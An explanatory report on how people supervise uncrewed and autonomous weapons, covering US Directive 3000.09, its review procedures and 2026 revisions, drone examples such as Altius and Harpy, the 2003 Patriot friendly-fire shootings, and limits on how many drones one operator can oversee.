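# Human supervision of uncrewed military systems and how states signal their autonomy

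## What does it mean for a person to supervise an uncrewed weapon?

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, vessel, ground vehicle or munition with no person aboard. A pilot steers some of them remotely over a radio or satellite link. Others carry software that does part of the pilot's work, such as holding a course without satellite navigation, picking a vehicle out of a video feed or flying the last stretch into a target. Armed forces now rely heavily on uncrewed systems. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande estimate that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine.

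Human supervision of an uncrewed weapon can range from steering it by hand to launching it with no way to call it back. When software does some of the work, it becomes harder to tell who controls an attack. The army that owns a drone can look up who approves its strikes, but an opposing commander watching it approach has to guess, perhaps within minutes. The guess matters because a strike that a government ordered calls for a different response from one that nobody ordered.

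### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps: searching an area, identifying what is there, tracking it, deciding whether to attack it, striking it and assessing the damage. Military writers call this sequence the kill chain, though they divide it in different ways. In every version, either a person or software can perform each step, and knowing which performs one step does not tell you which performs the next.

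People do nearly everything on a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission with a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. CSIS counts three to six people to hit one target with one drone: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

*Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (The War Zone, 2024) relays the American arms company Anduril's account of its 2023 demonstration, in which one soldier controlled a pair of Altius-600 drones, one with sensors and one with a warhead. The armed drone was a loitering munition, which can circle over an area until it has a target to dive into. The pair searched for signals of interest. After a positive identification of a surface-to-air missile site, the soldier marked it as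 hostile and authorised the strike. The software then sent the sensor drone to inspect the damage without waiting for a new order. The soldier made the decision to strike and did at least part of the identification, while software did much of the remaining work.

The steps can also be split between machines and passed from one person to another, so "the weapon" may be several aircraft and "the operator" may be several people in turn. The U.S. Army's *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* describes a 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in which two drones found, identified and located the threat and a third struck it. *US Army to fire armed LRPF from BlackHawk for Project Convergence* (Roaten, 2026) reports that about a month earlier, in Morocco, staff from the Army's programme office launched armed Altius-700M munitions and handed control of them to soldiers for the final phase. The U.S.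 Army (2026) reported that those tests included simultaneous strikes with two munitions on one day and three on another, with a single user managing them in flight.

Bondar and Mande conclude from this that the software which merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones should count as a weapon system, since it increasingly selects the targets while the drone only flies where it is sent. They expect the software will soon be able to select and engage targets without a human operator's approval. Their argument has force even for someone who doubts that timetable, because an inspector could examine a munition, find that it attacks only the target it receives, and still not know whether a person or a program chose that target.

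### Three categories and a loop

Much of the debate borrows its definitions from the US Department of Defense. The department issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The glossary of the 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has three categories.

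Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

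Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or fully autonomous depends almost entirely on who selects the target. The Department of Defense allows the software of a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and home in. The operator only has to choose what to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore carry out most of an attack by itself, and someone watching it fly might not be able to tell it from a fully autonomous one.

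Academics and journalists more often describe supervision in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop if they must approve each engagement, and on the loop if the machine proceeds unless they stop it. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. If no one can override an autonomous weapon after activation, the human is out of the loop.

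Semi-autonomous weapons only roughly match the idea of a person in the loop, for at least two reasons. An operator can approve several engagements at once by selecting a target group, so a person need not approve each shot. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which may have nobody in the loop in any ordinary sense after launch. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only after launch, so the department relies on tactics and procedure to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on.

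Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would stop using "loop" terms for such weapons. His former office at the Pentagon rewrote the directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and never uses the words "human in the loop". Those words suggest continuous oversight, which many existing weapons have never had. He imagines a pilot firing an air-to-air missile with AI targeting where communications are down. A commander has authorised force and the pilot has launched the missile, but no one can overrule it afterwards. Horowitz considers this human judgement, exercised before launch, and argues that it leaves a person accountable for the weapon.

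He is right about the text, and accountability may well be what matters most to a lawyer. In a crisis, though, it also matters whether anyone can still stop a weapon in flight. Horowitz's missile and a drone awaiting its operator's consent both involve human judgement, but only the drone can still be stopped. The loop terms, despite their faults, mark that difference.

### What a weapon can do and how its owner runs it

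The department defines autonomous weapons by capability and semi-autonomous weapons by intended use. An autonomous weapon can select its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is intended for use only against targets that a person has selected. A drone that can select its own targets would seem to fit both definitions if its owner intends to use it only against targets a person has selected. The two cases differ in control mode, which is the setting in which a system is running at a given moment, as distinct from what it is technically able to do.

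A simple case is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. A person normally controls it directly. Horowitz explains that when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the gun engages them faster than a human could. Switching modes changes the division of labour between the operator and the gun within seconds, without any change to the gun, radar or ship.

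Anduril's Altius drones are harder to classify. The company announced in 2022 that the Altius had demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike, target recognition and collaborative teaming," as quoted in Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. Just Security says the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself and notes that Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop." Yet the same article cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. If so, users run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, with a person in the loop.

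The company's other statements mostly support that reading but are not entirely consistent. It told The War Zone that a human operator "maintains custody of key decisions," including the order to strike once the system has identified a target, and that onboard software manages the last part of the flight after the order. But it also advertised "man-in-the-loop" targeting in which the operator keeps decisive control over "tasking and terminal execution." It is hard to tell from those two descriptions whether a soldier can call off an Altius in its final dive. The U.S. Army says its 2026 tests showed "mission execution autonomy," a phrase that could cover anything from following a route to choosing a target. All these statements come from the maker or the customer, and both have reasons to stress autonomy to one audience and human control to another.

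According to Just Security, system design and standard operating procedure together keep the Altius from releasing its weapon without the operator's consent. Removing a restraint built into the software would require changing the software, while an order would be enough to lift one that exists only as a rule, and neither change would alter the airframe.

The Israeli Harpy, at the other end, is a loitering munition that has been able to detect, attack and destroy air-defence radars without help since the early 1990s. The *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes it as "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI's website adds that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on where the target is. This detail matters most for classifying the weapon, because a crew that does not know where a radar is, or whether one is switched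 on, has chosen a type of target and an area to search but has hardly selected an individual target. Just Security concludes that the Harpy was "arguably" an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's technical definition from the start.

In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande claim that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but their definition is much stricter than the department's. They mean a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. (They are not entirely consistent, since later in the paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.) The Harpy's job is narrower. A working radar broadcasts its own position, and homing on a known type of transmission is far easier than recognising a tank under trees. A weapon can therefore meet the department's definition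 with fairly simple technology, provided that its targets are conspicuous enough.

The Harpy's maker has since developed the smaller Mini Harpy, which homes in on radar but also has a camera link to an operator. The operator can stop the attack at any stage, according to a company statement reported by Janes. The maker did not advertise this option for the original Harpy, and a news report that mentions a "Harpy" could mean either weapon.

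### A formation that scatters

Some cases remain unclear even to the people operating the weapon. Just Security describes one in which reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks and, 20 minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. At launch the case looks semi-autonomous, because a commander has selected a specific target group, and the department gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of such a group. But by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which leaves open whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

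Just Security leaves the answer open and criticizes the Pentagon for not making clear how narrowly a target group must be defined. The Department of Defense's glossary is somewhat clearer than the article suggests, since it states that neither a general class of targets nor a specific type, such as a particular model of tank, counts as a specific target group. A swarm that searches for any tank of the right model is therefore no longer doing what the commander approved, at least if nothing else ties those tanks to the original formation.

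Limiting the search to an area helps less than it seems to. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so before the drones have taken off, a tank from the formation could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, and the circle grows while they fly. It may also contain other tanks, and tanks whose crews are trying to surrender. If a surveillance drone had followed each vehicle without a break since the commander's decision, one could fairly call these the same targets in new places. But if the swarm has only a picture of what such a tank looks like and a search area, its software is making a new selection, and the attack has become autonomous partway through even though nobody changed a setting.

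With a working link, the swarm could send back what it detects and a person could choose again. Without one, the designers and commanders must have decided beforehand whether the drones search, turn back or crash harmlessly. According to Just Security, it is also uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully after the formation broke up.

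### Reach-back and escalation

Reach-back is the ability of a distant operator or commander to see what a deployed system is doing and to redirect or stop it. The operator needs both a view of the system and a command channel, because without the channel they can only watch, and without the view they have little basis for giving a command. An operator-supervised weapon depends on reach-back for its supervision. If the link fails, the operator still has the authority to intervene but no means of doing so, and the weapon does whatever its designers and users arranged for that event.

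Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Writing about uncrewed systems often describes two unwelcome routes to it. One is accidental escalation, which starts with an event that nobody intended. For example, a patrol boat might fire on a fishing vessel that its software misclassified as an attacker, or a drone with a broken navigation unit might cross a border, and the other side responds with force.

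Inadvertent escalation starts when an actor does something deliberately without foreseeing how it will affect the other side. A government might shoot down an uncrewed aircraft because no one will die and it expects a diplomatic protest. It might then discover that the owner considered the aircraft vital to its early warning and now fears an attack. The missile hit its intended target, but the government misjudged how the owner would react.

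Human supervision affects both accidental and inadvertent escalation. A person who can halt a malfunctioning weapon may prevent an accident or cut it short. Supervision is less helpful against inadvertent escalation, because a person in the loop can approve a disastrous strike as readily as a harmless one. The two kinds can also combine. If a drone fires by mistake and the victim believes that an officer approved the shot, the victim may deliberately retaliate for a decision that no one made. That danger depends on what the victim believes about the drone's control mode.

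### What a rival can see

Outsiders have little evidence of how an uncrewed weapon is supervised. Even its payload and range can be uncertain when its maker publicises it, as with Anduril's Altius-700. The ordinary version carries sensors, jammers or communications equipment, while the Altius-700M carries a warhead. When Anduril released footage of a helicopter launch in 2026, it referred to the drones simply as Altius-700s, but The Aviationist's *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril’s Altius-700* (2026) notes that one of them hit what appeared to be an armoured vehicle. That article gives the armed version a range of 160 kilometres, while Roaten, reporting from the Army's own tests a few months earlier, gives about 290.

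The control mode is even harder to observe. It may depend on a switch on a console, a line of code that requires approval, or an order to the crew, none of which changes how the weapon looks. The mode can also change after an inspection. Watching the weapon in action helps only a little, because a semi-autonomous munition may search, track and dive just as an autonomous one does, and any operator approval happens elsewhere. Proving the mode to a doubtful rival would be harder still, if a state could do it at all.

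Even after an attack, it may be unclear whether a person supervised the weapon. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya's civil war. According to Just Security, the drones engaged targets without a data connection to their operators, and some analysts inferred that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that description and says a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's precision strikes in full.

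## How do militaries build human control into a weapon and its use?

People can limit what an uncrewed weapon does long before launch. Engineers decide what its software can do, officials approve or reject the design, and a commander sets the terms of the mission. An operator then watches the weapon and may call it off. The early decisions matter most for a weapon that nobody can recall, because they are the only control anyone has over it.

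The United States is a useful example because its main rules are public. They are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023.

### Design and testing

The Department of Defense requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase is vague, but some of the requirements under it are fairly concrete. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone sent to attack a radar in one valley should therefore not try the next valley when it finds nothing. The weapon needs a working communications link to consult the operator, but it can break off without one if its software enforces the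 limits.

The operator's console has to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It must also report the system's status and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off.

Testers then check the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. They analyze the weapon by "operating state", which is roughly what it is doing or ready to do at a given moment. A "state transition matrix" records which states can follow which. A simple munition might go from searching to tracking, then to waiting for approval, then to attacking. If a software update let it go straight from tracking to attacking, it could attack without the operator's approval, even though each state still worked as before. After a weapon enters service, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing can therefore order separate tests for any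 new state, and a change to the matrix may mean testing the whole system again.

The department accepts some risk of failure. It wants to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures", but defines that as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It explicitly rejects the lowest possible risk as a goal, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

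Some evidence suggests that development teams follow the department's guidance unevenly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

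The sample is small, given that the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo that has less force than the directive. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because the directive requires many autonomous weapons to have a monitoring plan before they are fielded.

### Legal and senior review

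Lawyers must check that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the department intends to buy or modify complies with domestic law and the law of war. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

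Before development, the reviewers check that the weapon is designed to keep to its limits of time and area, that its way of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the developers have a credible test plan. Before fielding, they check that testers have shown that technicians can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that operators have adequate training. An approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially.

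The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they target equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting equipment;
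- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for defending bases and ships covers guns like the Phalanx. An incoming missile leaves little time for approval, and shooting it down usually endangers fewer people than letting it through. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vessels is harder to justify this way, because the operator may be far away and the protected vessel has nobody aboard. A gun on a drone boat could fire at an approaching crewed craft. The restriction to equipment targets may not rule this out, since a crewed boat is still equipment.

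Other systems fall outside the directive altogether, including mines, cyber tools, unarmed platforms and anything that does not count as a weapon system. The last exclusion is becoming more important because it is unclear whether the directive covers the target-assigning software that the CSIS paper argues should count as a weapon system.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may request the waiver. As the directive is worded, the waiver lifts only the senior review, so the separate requirements to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it still apply.

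Congress has gradually required more reporting on these decisions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces the changes through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the 2026 act, the department must also notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must be unclassified and state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the department may attach a classified annex. *The NDAA* points out a gap in this requirement: the department need not send another notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

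The public learns much less about these reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That goes further than the text, which sets out a procedure for approving such weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether any has been approved as long as the department does not disclose the outcomes.

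### The order, the mode and the abort

Once a weapon is in service, the commander's order sets many of the limits that would otherwise depend on a pilot's judgement. Suppose a commander sends loitering munitions against one type of air-defence radar, inside a box 20 kilometres wide, for 40 minutes after friendly aircraft have left. Restricting the target type protects trucks and houses. The box protects a neighbouring country that operates the same radar, and the time limit protects friendly aircraft due back later. If the commander sets one limit wrongly, the other two may not prevent the resulting harm.

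Rules of engagement add conditions on when a military may use force at all, for example only after a hostile act. Software can check time and location fairly easily, but judging whether an approaching boat has shown hostile intent is much harder to program. A commander who cares about that condition therefore has good reason to keep a person involved in the attack.

The Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must also use each weapon in line with its testing, training and approval. A commander therefore may not let a munition that the department fielded as semi-autonomous choose its own targets without a senior review or a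 waiver.

Under this rule, a weapon that the department intends to have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs senior review, but one intended only for semi-autonomous use does not, even if its software could in principle select targets. A drone like the Altius might therefore enter service without the three officials considering its autonomous behaviour. The directive's ban on unapproved uses might then be the only barrier to using it autonomously.

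During the mission, the operator's ability to supervise depends on the console, the link and how much else the operator has to watch. Someone who sees a problem needs a way to stop the attack, which operator-supervised weapons must have by definition. For AI more generally, the department has adopted a "governable" principle, under which deployed systems that show unintended behaviour should have some means of disengagement or deactivation. The principle does not specify whether a person or the software should disengage the system.

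It also leaves open how late in an attack the abort must still work. Just Security notes that people largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and gave up control only for the final dive. An operator can fairly claim to have controlled such an attack, yet be unable to stop it if a bus pulls up beside the target during the dive.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

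The directive does not require a person in the loop, as Horowitz's example of the air-to-air missile showed. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the rule requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

Officials do not always describe the policy this way. In the summer of 2026, a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that an operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such statement. The official may have meant that a person always decides to use the weapon, which would be consistent with the text. But a foreign government that took the sentence literally would expect a person to approve every strike, which the directive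 does not guarantee.

The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, described an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 version has only "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change does not allow software to supervise software.

The more serious criticism is that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal or agreed meaning, as Just Security observes, even though the phrase recurs in Pentagon directives and international debates. In the official reply, given in 2016, the US Mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's operating environment.

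The reply is a reasonable defence of flexibility. A rule strict enough for a drone hunting vehicles near a town would make a ship's missile defences useless, since the ship might have only seconds to react. But the reply does not explain how anyone would recognise a violation. Two officers could disagree about whether human judgement was sufficient for the same weapon and mission, and nothing in the directive would settle the matter. The requirements on area, duration and testing probably constrain weapons more than the phrase about human judgement does, because an inspector with access to the software and test records could at least check whether they were met.

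### The overdue rewrite

President Trump signed the memorandum ordering the update on 5 June 2026, so the 90-day deadline fell on 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires the department to review the directive every year. CSIS notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle.

No new version appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it. Congress should find out either way under the 30-day briefing rule, but that briefing need not be public.

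The memorandum gives mixed clues about what the new version will contain. The president wants agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." He also wants AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The paragraph on Directive 3000.09 orders "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It does not mention the standard of appropriate human judgement, so the department could keep, tighten or loosen it. Some of the relevant policy may never become public, because the president also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

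Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which the armed forces depend. It followed a dispute in February over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

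In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, is less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. Soldiers do have a strong interest in weapons that work, but that may not be enough to ensure reliability if they are ordered to field weapons quickly.

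### Congress and the new command

Several members of Congress want to set part of the policy themselves rather than leave it to the Pentagon. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the 2027 defence bill with detailed rules for autonomous weapons. The rules cover supervision, termination, fail-safes and record-keeping, and would create a repository of incidents. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* traces much of the language to Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon would also have to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

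An incident repository could be the most useful of these, because units have little reason to publicize their malfunctions and investigators can usually learn only from those that someone records. However, the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what such judgment would involve. Basumallik and his co-authors add that the committee's text does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one.

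Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would write the 2023 directive into law, which would make its review procedure harder for a defence secretary to abolish. That would be a real achievement, but a smaller one than an article in Small Wars Journal claims. According to the article, the amendment would block the removal of people from the kill chain, but the directive already permits weapons that select and engage targets without further input from an operator.

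The House committee's summer version was less strict. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

None of this is law yet. The House and Senate both released new versions of the bill on 8 December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), and the headline suggests that the two chambers still disagree on some points. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, calls the House committee's text the final version. Provisions from the June draft may not survive unchanged. Basumallik and his co-authors had warned that the final text on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from the committees' drafts.

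The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up a component command beneath it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations, and the president is due to receive a nominee for commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

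The command's mission, as stated in the memo, is about building uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange." The mission statement does not mention human control, though a one-page memo may not be the place for it. The command's powers could matter more, because Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", presumably including some of the services' role in developing and buying equipment. Under the directive, the military departments develop weapons, test them and submit them for review, while combatant commanders use them as approved. The new command might do both, as US Special Operations Command already does. That would put an organisation with a mandate to build quickly in charge of more of the checks on its own weapons.

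### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Some lawmakers worry about American troops as well as civilians. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a June letter how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting tools. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how friendly fire can happen even when trained people operate the weapon.

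A Patriot battery fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew sits in a cabin and watches a screen, where symbols represent objects that the computer has already classified as friendly, hostile or unknown. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve each shot. In automatic mode the system fires at whatever it classifies as a qualifying threat unless the crew intervenes.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

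A crew decided to fire on the Tornado with almost no information independent of the computer, which had misidentified the aircraft. The British inquiry found that the computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage what looked like an attack on themselves. The criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the crew could not compare its picture with anyone else's because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived.

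The control mode seems to have been decisive in the Navy case. According to Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, the battery's computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An order was given to ready the launchers, but there was no order to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that Patriot batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also criticised the Army for running Patriot largely automatically and training crews to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and very few Iraqi missiles.

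Patriot can look very safe or very dangerous, depending on whether its errors are counted per flight or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But by the board's count the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Genuine threats were so rare that even an uncommon error could account for a large share of the engagements. The rate per flight is the better guide to the risk a pilot ran on one flight. The rate per engagement is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to believe a hostile symbol, though eleven engagements are too few for a precise rate.

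John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army, blamed the shootings on two long-standing habits. Designers had automated whatever they could without thinking enough about what that left the crew to do, and the Army had trained crews in routine drills rather than in judging when the computer might be wrong. He also found that tests before the war had revealed classification problems that the Army did not adequately address.

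The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. The Army revised the software and training after the war, but Hawley was still arguing in 2017 that crews needed much deeper expertise to supervise such a system. Under today's directive, a Patriot battery guarding an air base against missiles would probably qualify for the exemption for operator-supervised defences, so it would not need the three senior officials' approval. The Army would still have to test it realistically and train its crews to understand its limitations.

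## How many machines can one person supervise?

An operator with the authority to stop an attack can use it only if they notice a problem in time to act. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had very little time to decide, but they had only one battery to supervise. Someone who divides their attention evenly among 30 drones sees each one for two seconds a minute. If one drone picks the wrong vehicle and hits it ten seconds later, the operator has had time to look at only five of the 30.

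Armed forces still want one person to run many machines, partly because a single first-person-view drone can now occupy a whole crew.

### The fan-out formula

Roboticists use "fan-out" to mean the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it on each occasion. The number of robots is then:

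N = NT/IT + 1

After dealing with one robot, the operator has NT seconds before it needs attention again. Each of the other robots takes IT seconds, so the operator can attend to NT/IT of them in that time, which makes NT/IT + 1 robots in total. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and each interaction takes 10, the operator can handle ten drones. In contact with an enemy, the same drone might need attention after 20 seconds, and the operator might need 20 seconds to study what it has found. The limit then drops to two.

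Designers can raise the limit by making robots more independent or easier to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich warn that these goals can conflict, because a more independent robot may need more complicated instructions. They also note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful.

For weapons, the harder problem is deciding what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich give a robot's speed towards its goal as an example of a performance measure, but acknowledge that a robot can score well while heading into a dead end. A munition moving quickly towards the wrong truck would also score well. An operator supervising a weapon needs to know how soon it could do something they would want to stop, which may be much sooner than it needs help with flying.

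### What the formula leaves out

The formula works best when machines need attention one at a time, but drones approaching the same position are likely to find targets at about the same moment. If ten of them need a decision at once and each decision takes ten seconds, the last drone waits 90 seconds before the operator gets to it. If the chance to strike lasts only 20 seconds, the operator can decide for only two drones, and the designers must have decided in advance what the other eight will do.

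Switching between machines also takes time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the formula assumes ideal switching and ignores false alarms. If an operator needs five seconds to remember what a drone was doing, a ten-second interaction takes 15 seconds and the limit falls from ten drones to seven. Olsen and Goodrich accept that working memory is limited and that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows.

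Some corrections raise the limit instead. In the mathematical analysis and simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the maximum team size always matched or exceeded the fan-out estimate, and the order in which the operator served the robots made a difference. However, the simulated robots were surveying an area, so a robot that had to wait only lost time. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues proposed a model that they found more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. The figures of ten and two are therefore more useful as an illustration of how quickly the limit can change than as a rule for staffing a drone unit.

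An operator can also lose track of the group as a whole. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy changed little when the number of drones varied slightly from one clip to the next, but it dropped when the number jumped by eight or more. After a small decrease, people tended to report a heavier workload than if the number had stayed the same. This could matter in combat, where a swarm shrinks as the enemy shoots drones down and grows when reinforcements arrive. However, the volunteers only watched the drones and never judged a target or gave an order.

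### One commander and 100 vehicles

The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme on swarm tactics run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" The study covered two commanders during an exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. Both had helped develop the system. They usually took turns, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional map of a training town. Small drones and ground robots searched the town for mock enemies, explosives and a high-value target.

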